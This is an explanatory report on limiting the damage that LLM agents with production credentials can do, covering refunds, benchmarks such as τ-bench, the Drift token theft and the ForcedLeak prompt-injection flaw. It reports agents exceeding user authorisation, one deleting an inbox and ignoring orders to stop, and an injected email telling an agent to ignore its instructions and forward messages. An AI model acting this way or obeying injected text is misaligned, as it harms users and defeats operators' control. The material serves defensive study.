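# Containing language model agents that hold production credentials in support, operations, commerce, banking and healthcare

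## What changes when a language model can act on live systems

A language model produces text. An agent is a language model that can use other software, called tools, and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. Companies now connect agents to production systems, the live databases, servers, payment accounts and medical records that customers and patients depend on. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and decides what it can access. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misreads a question may have moved money before anyone sees the mistake.

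Containment means setting limits on an agent's actions that apply no matter what the model decides. Following a single request through the system shows where these limits can go.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 parcel never arrived and asks for the money back. (Refunding a lost order is one of the stock examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*.) The shop's software sends the model text containing the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and a list of tools with a description of each. One tool looks up orders and another issues refunds. The model answers with a tool call, which is a short structured request that names the look-up tool and gives the order number.

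So far nothing has happened to any order. *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's code reads the request, queries the order database and adds the result to the conversation. The result shows that the courier has lost the parcel, and the model emits a second tool call, this time for a $60 refund. The code forwards it to the payment company with a secret key. The payment company's system checks the key, moves the money and returns a confirmation. The code adds that to the conversation too, and the model replies to the customer without making another tool call. This is an ordinary programming loop in which, as long as the model's output contains a tool call, the code runs it and returns the result to the model.

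The payment company receives a valid key, an order number and an amount, but not the conversation. It can't tell from these whether the courier lost the parcel or the customer invented the story.

The shop's code stands between the model and the live system, so the operator can use it to limit what the model fills in. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply anything the code already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should have no field for the order number, and the code should supply it, so the model can't enter a wrong one. OpenAI also offers a setting that forces every tool call into the declared format, but a $600 refund fits that format even if the customer is owed $60. For this kind of tool, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on agents in digital and physical settings, identifies the remaining question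 as whether the valid call did what the user wanted.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment the agent runs in, and the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. Other writers use "harness" for the software that runs the agent's loop. Anthropic argues that a well-trained model can still do damage through a badly configured harness or a tool that permits too much.

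### A request to the model and a limit on it

The secret key used for the refund is a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that the caller may act. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and data it permits. The shop's key might permit refunds of any size on any order, as well as payouts to new bank accounts, or it might permit only refunds of up to $100. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, gives each user or program only the access its task needs, which for this agent means the key limited to $100 refunds.

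In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's scope (what it can reach) and its independence (how much it does without human involvement) as separately adjustable. An agent that can reach only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many tools may stop and ask before each step. An operator can therefore restrict what an agent reaches without changing how often it must ask for approval, and vice versa.

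The shop could also instruct the agent in its prompt never to refund more than $100 without a manager's approval. The agent would usually comply, but the prompt can't guarantee it. If the credential itself only allows refunds up to $100, the payment company will reject a $600 refund no matter how the model arrived at it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction between prompts and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, and boundaries in its environment, which limit what it can reach.

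*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed a user's instructions. The researchers built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of this. They deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible, so that only the user's instructions ruled it out. They ran four current models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the setup. Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%).

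In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%) than under malicious text planted in their environment (17.6%), so an operator who worries only about attackers misses a good part of the problem. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which tasks led agents to ask.

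The 19.2% figure shows that none of the 24 setups obeyed written limits every time. It is not an estimate of how often deployed agents overstep, because the tasks were derived from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and 242 of the 286 are variations that the researchers generated from the originals.

A written limit can also drop out of the model's working text. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest deletions in her inbox and wait for her approval. The agent seems to have lost the instruction while condensing a large volume of mail. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, describes similar cases in which users also failed to redirect the agent, and only action from outside the conversation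 stopped it.

### Three causes of harm

An agent can cause harm through its own error, such as refunding the wrong order or treating a question about a refund as a request for one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

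An outsider can also deceive the agent, either by lying, as they might to a human clerk, or by prompt injection, a technique specific to language models. In prompt injection, the outsider places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email containing instructions to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. This can work because the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the results of every tool call all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which parts carry authority. In the refund case, an attacker could put such text in the complaint or in a delivery note that the look-up tool returns.

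The remaining cause is a stolen payment key, which lets a thief send refund requests straight to the payment company without using the agent. These requests bypass the model's training, the prompt and any check in the shop's code. Only the key's scope and how quickly the operator cancels it limit the loss.

The causes can overlap, since a deceived agent may hand over a key that it can read, but they are still worth separating because they respond to different remedies. A better model may make fewer errors and resist more injections, but it doesn't prevent the use of a stolen credential. A narrower scope reduces the damage in all three cases. Anthropic's list instead groups injection and conventional hacking as external attack, and adds users who direct an agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness.

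### The containment problem

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because companies keep giving agents more access. Anthropic's engineers write that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier.

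The access that makes an agent useful also determines how much harm its errors can do. A shop's agent needs a key that can issue refunds in order to return $60 to a customer whose parcel was lost, and the same key lets it send $60 by mistake to a customer whose parcel arrived. Revoking the key would remove that risk, but the agent could no longer do the job it was deployed for.

If the key permits refunds of up to $100 and the payment company accepts at most 200 a day, the shop can lose at most $20,000 a day, whether through a model's error, a customer's manipulation or theft. The operator can calculate this maximum in advance without knowing anything about the model. Without caps, the shop could lose everything in the account in a day. The caps still allow 200 wrong refunds of $100, and they block the refund of a customer who is rightly owed $600, so a member of staff must handle it.

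It also matters whether the operator can reverse the action. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, or if undoing it would cost about as much as the harm. By that definition many small refunds are irreversible in practice, since recovering $60 from a customer can easily take $60 of staff time. The usual precaution is human approval, which requires a person to confirm the action before it takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking only after an irreversible step as "notification rather than control".

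*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer chains of them, and recommends placing human decisions according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each step. People's attention is also limited. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and reviewed them less carefully as they received more.

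### What agents were doing in early 2026

The broadest evidence on how operators handle this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, and on Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Claude itself labelled the calls, reading each one in context and judging how risky it was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a human was present.

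| What Claude judged about the sampled tool calls | Share |
|---|---|
| Came from an agent with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| Appeared to have a human involved in some way | 73% |
| Appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| Belonged to software engineering | nearly 50% |

No other field, including customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, made up more than a few percentage points. Claude also scored groups of similar calls for risk from 1 to 10. The riskier groups included retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and putting bug fixes into live web applications (3.6). Human involvement fell as work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

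In the Claude Code data, people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the company concedes other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder work, and because the product required manual approval by default, some of the change may only be people adjusting their settings. Watching and stepping in also suits programming unusually well, because a programmer can test the result before releasing it, while a refund or a prescription can't be tested that way before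 it is issued.

The headline figures are reassuring but need careful interpretation, partly because they cover only one provider's customers from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude often detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff may review actions later, where Anthropic cannot observe them. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real work.

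The 0.8% figure is the easiest to misread because Anthropic sampled individual calls and could not group them into jobs. Agents that make many calls therefore dominate the sample. A coding agent can make hundreds of harmless file edits in one session, while the refund described above took two tool calls, one of which moved money. A small share of calls may therefore represent a large share of the jobs that matter in a shop or a bank. Even so, 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the separate percentages don't show how many of those involved a safeguard or a person.

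Having a person involved is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial with 50 professional analysts in which researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

No repeat of the tool-call sample seems to have appeared since February. The closest successor, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring and monitoring software, the kind of work that involves production systems, rose from 14% to 21%.

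A bigger change came in August, when Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default on most Claude Code plans. An automated classifier now reviews each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were by then approving 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and the testers had less to lose by approving a dangerous command because they were not working on their own code. Still, the gap is large, and February's figures on manual approval describe a default that most of those users no longer have. The classifier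 missed about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Five questions for each case

Averages drawn mostly from programming are a poor guide to a particular agent in support, operations, commerce, banking or healthcare. Five questions help distinguish these agents.

- Who can send text to the agent? If only employees can, deception is harder than if any stranger can open a chat or send an email.
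- What do its credentials permit? The answer lies in the scope of the keys and tokens, whatever the prompt asks.
- Can anyone undo an error, and at what cost?
- How soon does someone notice? A wrong refund may surface at the end of the month, a deleted database within minutes.
- Who bears the loss? An operator that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit them, and a weaker one when the bill falls on a customer or a patient.

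## Customer support: testing whether an agent follows the rules every time

The refund in the previous section was easy to decide because the courier had lost the parcel and the shop owed the money. A support agent also has to turn people down and give the same answer to every customer with the same problem. Anyone can open a chat with it, and its credentials let it pay out money or cancel bookings, so an operator wants to know beforehand how often it will break the rules. In June 2024, Sierra, which sells customer service agents, released a widely used test of this called τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench").

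### An imaginary shop and an imaginary airline

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) sets up two fictional businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop's database has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline's has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each business the agent receives a written policy and 13 to 15 tools, roughly half of which can change the database.

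A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and wants to hear both figures. She is also described as in debt, sad and very brief. The researchers worded each of the 165 instructions so that the policy would allow only one correct result.

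When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and the two must match exactly. In the Mei Davis case, the only change should be the return of the bottle. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. It can otherwise word its replies as it likes and look things up in any order.

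The tools enforce a few of the rules. If the agent enters a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the written policy. For example, the number of free bags depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. A τ-bench score therefore largely measures how well an agent follows rules that the tools don't enforce.

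### A certificate that the policy forbids

In the tenth airline task, a customer named Ethan Martin had a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent send a travel certificate for a delay only after it has confirmed the facts and the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation. Martin doesn't want to do either, so the airline owes him nothing.

The agent should look up his profile and reservation, then decline. It also has a tool that sends certificates. The tool needs only a customer and an amount, and it doesn't check whether he has changed his booking. The agent scores 1 if it declines, which leaves the database unchanged, and 0 if it sends him $150, because the final database then contains a certificate that the correct one lacks.

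The task's original answer key wrongly included sending the $150, so an agent failed if it followed the policy and passed if it broke the policy by sending exactly that amount. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected the key in *SABER* when they audited the benchmark at Amazon.

Even when the answer key is correct, a pass can overstate how well the agent did. An agent that does nothing may pass a task whose right answer is to change nothing. The policy requires an agent to ask the customer to confirm before it returns an item, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can skip this step and still score 1.

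### pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, because a language model's output varies from run to run, as does the simulated customer's. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The ordinary success rate is pass^1.

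Suppose the researchers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Their estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average this over all the tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain nothing but successes, so n has to be at least k. An agent that succeeds in 3 runs out of 4 offers six possible pairs of runs, and three of those pairs are all successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% would give 56%. That shortcut overestimates reliability on average, because raising a noisy figure to a power exaggerates lucky results more than it penalises unlucky ones.

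Three agents with the same average can differ a great deal on this measure:

| How the agent reaches a 90% average | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, depending on how its failures are spread.

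If real requests resemble the tasks, all three agents will get about 100 conversations in 1,000 wrong, but the remedies differ. For the agent in the bottom row, the operator can find the one kind of request in ten that always goes wrong and send it to staff. That won't work for the agent in the top row, because no kind of request always goes wrong, and two customers with identical problems may get different answers.

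Programmers use a confusingly similar measure, pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that works. For the agent in the top row, pass@8 is nearly 100%, so readers of a sales brochure should check which symbol it uses.

### Scores from 2024 to December 2026

In the original tests, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks in a single attempt. Its retail pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to fail every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have succeeded quite reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

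Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o was at fault. In just over half, it entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules. For example, one rule allows a single exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item before asking about the second, so the customer couldn't exchange the second item. In the rest, it finished only part of the job.

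Those figures are now out of date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom business in which the customer also has tools, as when a caller has to change settings on their own phone. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. That difficulty has since almost disappeared from the scores. By late November 2026, the top score on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, was 99.1%, and the next two models were within half a point.

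Banking has proved harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. Many of the bank's tools appear only in those documents, so an agent can't use them until it finds the right page. The average task requires about 19 documents and 9 or 10 tool calls. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and then to raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open. If the agent handles the requests in that order, the customer doesn't get the increase.

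In March 2026 the best agent succeeded on 25.5% of the banking tasks, and no agent succeeded on more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. Searching for documents was only part of the difficulty, since the top score rose only to 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave the agents every document they needed. On 1 December 2026 Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, about double the 25.5% from March, although the two groups may have set up their agents differently.

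Artificial Analysis reports averages for these tests, not pass^k. The omission matters a lot in banking, where an average of 51.3% is compatible with a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%. It hardly matters in telecom, because an agent that averages 99.1% must have a pass^8 of at least 93%.

### Faults in the answer key

The error in Ethan Martin's certificate was one of several. Cuadron and colleagues found that task errors limited scores to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail, however good the agent. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one.

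Researchers at Princeton used this audit in their own measurements. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in grading or specification. The 13 agents they list scored between 21% and 59% on all 50 tasks. On the 26 tasks without known faults, reported in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the range was 32% to 83%. Some of the 24-point rise in the top score may come from removing hard tasks along with faulty ones, and with only 26 tasks left, each is worth nearly four points.

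Sierra has since adopted many of the corrections. *τ³-Bench*, its March 2026 release that added the banking tasks, includes repairs from Amazon, Anthropic and others to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Airline scores from before and after the repairs are not comparable, even though both carry the name τ-bench.

### Princeton's measures of reliability

pass^k still reduces a conversation to success or failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure more than that. They ask whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, whether its confidence is a guide to its errors, and how serious its rule-breaking is. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA,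 a set of general research tasks for AI assistants. The agents attempted each task five times. They then faced five rewordings of it, tools with a 20% chance of failing, and data in altered formats.

The researchers measure consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the agent performs well. One agent in the Princeton table solved 32.1% of the tasks with a consistency of 0.69, while another solved 78.5% with a consistency of 0.50. The first agent is more consistent mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

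Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many were still sensitive to wording, so a customer who asks to "end my plan" may get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription".

A common plan is to let the agent handle easy cases and pass doubtful ones to a person, but that works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, then compared every success with every failure to see how often the success had the higher rating. Guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent in the table reached 68%, and another that solved 80.8% of the tasks reached only 52%. These figures are rough because each rests on a couple of dozen failures, but they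 are low enough that an operator shouldn't count on an agent to flag its own mistakes.

The newest models broke the fewest rules, and most of their violations were mild. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry a shop or airline. A language model did the judging in this part of the study, so these results contain some error.

### Relying on a published score

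A score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, and the harness can matter more than the model. Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists OpenAI's o4-mini at both 56% and 18% with the same level of reasoning but different harnesses. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed another agent's results because the examples in its prompt included tasks from the test. The hosting company also makes a difference. Steel.dev, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists single runs of Claude Fable 5.1 on the corrected airline tasks at 74.7%, 76.7% and 79.3%, depending on whose servers ran the model.

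An operator choosing between two models can reasonably ignore a gap of three or four points between their scores. It can use the scores to rule out weak candidates if both come from the same version of the tasks and the same kind of harness, but it can't infer from them how often its own agent will go wrong.

How much unreliability an operator can tolerate also depends on whether a person checks the agent's output first. Rabanser and colleagues argue that staff who check an agent's drafts may find it useful even if it gets one task in ten wrong with no obvious pattern, but that the same agent could be unacceptable working on its own.

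### Fraud, large losses and other people's rulebooks

Some of the simulated customers press for things the policy forbids. But each follows a fixed instruction through one conversation, whereas a fraudster can come back and try something else. Rabanser and colleagues also left deliberate attacks out of their study. The arithmetic of pass^k gives a rough idea of how much persistence helps. If an agent correctly refuses a forbidden refund 90% of the time, a customer who opens eight separate chats has a 57% chance of getting it at least once, unless a control outside the model, such as a cap on refunds per customer, stops them.

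Agents can accept false claims even when nobody is attacking them. In one banking task, the system lists a dispute as still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Shi and colleagues found that many agents credited the account without checking. This error accounted for only about 4% of failures in their test, where few customers had any reason to lie. A public chat window will attract more people who do, including some who want other people's records rather than refunds.

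Asking customers for confirmation can catch requests the agent has misunderstood. Cuadron and colleagues had the agent describe each change in plain words and get the customer's consent before making it, and they also reminded it of the rules. About one step in six changes anything, so the interruptions were few. On the corrected airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5 from 78.9% to 82.0%, though Claude's score fell slightly in retail. Confirmation doesn't prevent rule violations that the customer wants, such as issuing a certificate the airline doesn't owe, because the customer will agree to them.

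The score also doesn't reflect how much money a mistake loses. An agent that forgets to mention a tracking number scores 0, and so does one that refunds the wrong order. Suppose one agent makes 100 mistakes of $20 in every 1,000 conversations, and another makes 20 mistakes of $2,000. The second scores higher, at 98% against 90%, but loses $40,000 against the first agent's $2,000. Real losses do tend to be uneven. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The Princeton study improves on this scoring by grading violations as low, medium or high, but the grades don't give an operator a sum to compare with its budget.

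The rules also don't belong to any real company. When Yao and colleagues withheld the written policy from GPT-4o, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, because common sense is a fair guide to tasks like returning a water bottle. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent's score on ordinary rules is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform at a company with unusual ones. Scores from text conversations are also a poor guide for a company whose customers phone. Sierra reported in March 2026 that voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% of tasks amid realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Many of the calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or an email address.

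An operator can build the same kind of test from its own policy and a copy of its own database. A simulated retail conversation cost about $0.61 at 2024 prices, so running all 115 tasks eight times would have cost only about $560. Writing the tasks is the hard part. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities, and the Amazon audit still found many.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

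In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew and applied, but Air Canada refused, so he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

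In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Small-claims rulings like this one don't bind other courts. Winning took Moffatt about 15 months and depended on a screenshot he had kept, and many people would have given up over that amount.

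τ-bench could easily have missed the chatbot's mistake. Its scoring checks that certain facts appear in the agent's messages, and it doesn't penalise a false promise that appears beside them. The database would have been correct as well, because the chatbot could only answer questions. No money moved until Moffatt filed a claim, and the airline then had the chance to refuse it.

An agent with a refund tool would have removed that pause. If it had misread the policy in the same way, it could have paid Moffatt immediately, and the airline would have borne the loss, perhaps without noticing. To get the money back, the airline would have had to pursue a bereaved customer for C$650. If an agent instead cancels a reservation by mistake, the customer may have no seat on the plane and has to prove the error before anyone corrects it.

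## Customer records: stored access tokens and messages from strangers

Customers will discover a missing booking by the time of the flight, but they may never learn that their personal details have leaked, and nobody can retrieve the copies. Two cases from 2025 show how software that serves or sells to customers can expose their records. In August, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, a chat agent for company websites, to copy data from the companies that used it. In September, researchers disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, a platform for building agents, that let a stranger use text to misdirect an agent with access to private records.

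Both cases involve Salesforce, which makes Agentforce and sells the databases where many companies keep their contacts, sales and support requests. The cases need different remedies because the thieves in the Drift case bypassed the model, while the Agentforce flaw depended on manipulating it.

### How the Drift tokens worked

SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a connector for Drift, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. The connector copies the details visitors give in a chat into the Salesforce database of the company using Drift. It gets access through OAuth, a standard that lets outside software use an account without knowing its password. Someone at the company approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues an access token and a longer-lived refresh token. The connector sends the access token with each request. When that token expires, the connector uses the refresh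 token to get a new access token without further approval.

Salesloft therefore held tokens for many other companies' databases. According to SecurityWeek, hackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how the hackers got into the GitHub account. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

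In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the copying from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves counted each company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported them in bulk. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Customers sometimes paste these into support cases when they ask for help.

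A connector that files a visitor's name and email address has no obvious need to read thousands of support cases, but these tokens allowed it. The thieves used valid tokens to query Salesforce directly, so Drift's language model played no part in the theft. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is a count of those at risk rather than of confirmed thefts. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but that the thieves might have had access to one email account connected to Drift.

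### What revocation stopped

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, which means the system that issued them stopped accepting them. They had to revoke both kinds because a thief with a working refresh token could have obtained new access tokens. The revocation cut off every customer, including those who had lost nothing, so the companies didn't need to work out which customers the thieves had robbed. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

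The revocation came 12 days after the first known copying. It stopped the thieves from using those tokens again, but Larsen warned separately that they might already have the data. Any password they had found in a support case would keep working until its owner changed it.

At first, customers had little reason to look for exposed passwords. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce to invalidate the existing tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) found no indication in it that anyone had stolen them. Google published its warning on 26 August and added on 28 August that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had indicated that the theft affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce, but Google now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to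 Drift as compromised.

### Limiting what a stolen token can do

The most direct remedy is to narrow the token's scope. If Drift's token could only add new contacts, a thief could fill the database with junk but couldn't export anything. However, the chat agent couldn't recognise a visitor as an existing customer with an open complaint. A compromise would let the agent look up names but not the text of support cases.

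Making tokens expire sooner also helps, but not enough on its own. The thieves were active for at least ten days, so tokens that expired after an hour would have forced them to keep getting new ones. But they had also stolen refresh tokens, which are made for getting new access tokens. A program can also copy a lot of data in an hour. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), so 10,000 support cases take five requests. At one request a second, a thief could copy 7.2 million records before an hour-long token expired. Short-lived tokens therefore also need a narrow scope and preferably a daily cap on records, like the cap on refunds in the shop example.

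Salesforce could also accept a token only from the internet addresses of the company it was issued to. Of the 20 suspicious addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This rule would have rejected requests from all 18. It might not have stopped the theft altogether, because the hackers had also gained access to Drift's cloud servers and might have been able to send requests from there.

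### ForcedLeak: a stranger's text beside private records

Companies use Agentforce to build agents that carry out multi-step sales, marketing and commerce tasks without constant supervision. Noma Security, which sells protection for agents, found a flaw in Agentforce and named it ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

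The agent read text from the public, had access to private records, and could send data outside the company. A stranger could therefore use prompt injection to make it look up records and send them out. The stranger didn't need to steal an access token, because the agent already had one. Making tokens expire sooner wouldn't have helped, since a working agent always has a valid token.

The evidence of harm is much weaker than in the Drift case. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a method that attackers could have used, not a theft from a named company. Noma had also recently raised $100 million for its agent security product, which gave it a commercial reason to present the flaw as serious. The flaw was real, though, and Salesforce released patches for it.

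Salesforce's main fix was a list of approved web addresses, called Trusted URLs. Since 8 September 2025, it has blocked Agentforce agents from sending output to any address not on the customer's list. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce also secured an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. An approved address is safe only while someone trustworthy controls it, so the list needs regular checking.

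The update was mandatory, and customers' administrators had to list every outside domain their agents used or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. PromptArmor, a security company, advises against approving whole sites where anyone can post, because an attacker can post there too.

### Removing one of the three conditions

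Security researchers call this combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", a phrase that TechTarget quotes from the security company Capsule. The stranger's text gives the agent its instruction, the records contain the data, and the way out lets the data reach the stranger. Completely removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak, but also takes away something a support team uses.

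**Untrusted text.** An agent that reads only what employees write is safe from outsiders' instructions, but it can't read customers' messages, which is most of the job. A less drastic option is to have a model with no access to records read the messages. It passes only an order number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "parcel late" or "wrong item", to a separate program, which looks up the order. A stranger's instructions can't get through because neither field accepts free text. A written summary would not be safe, since a deceived model could copy the instructions into it. With this design, staff must handle every complaint that doesn't fit the list.

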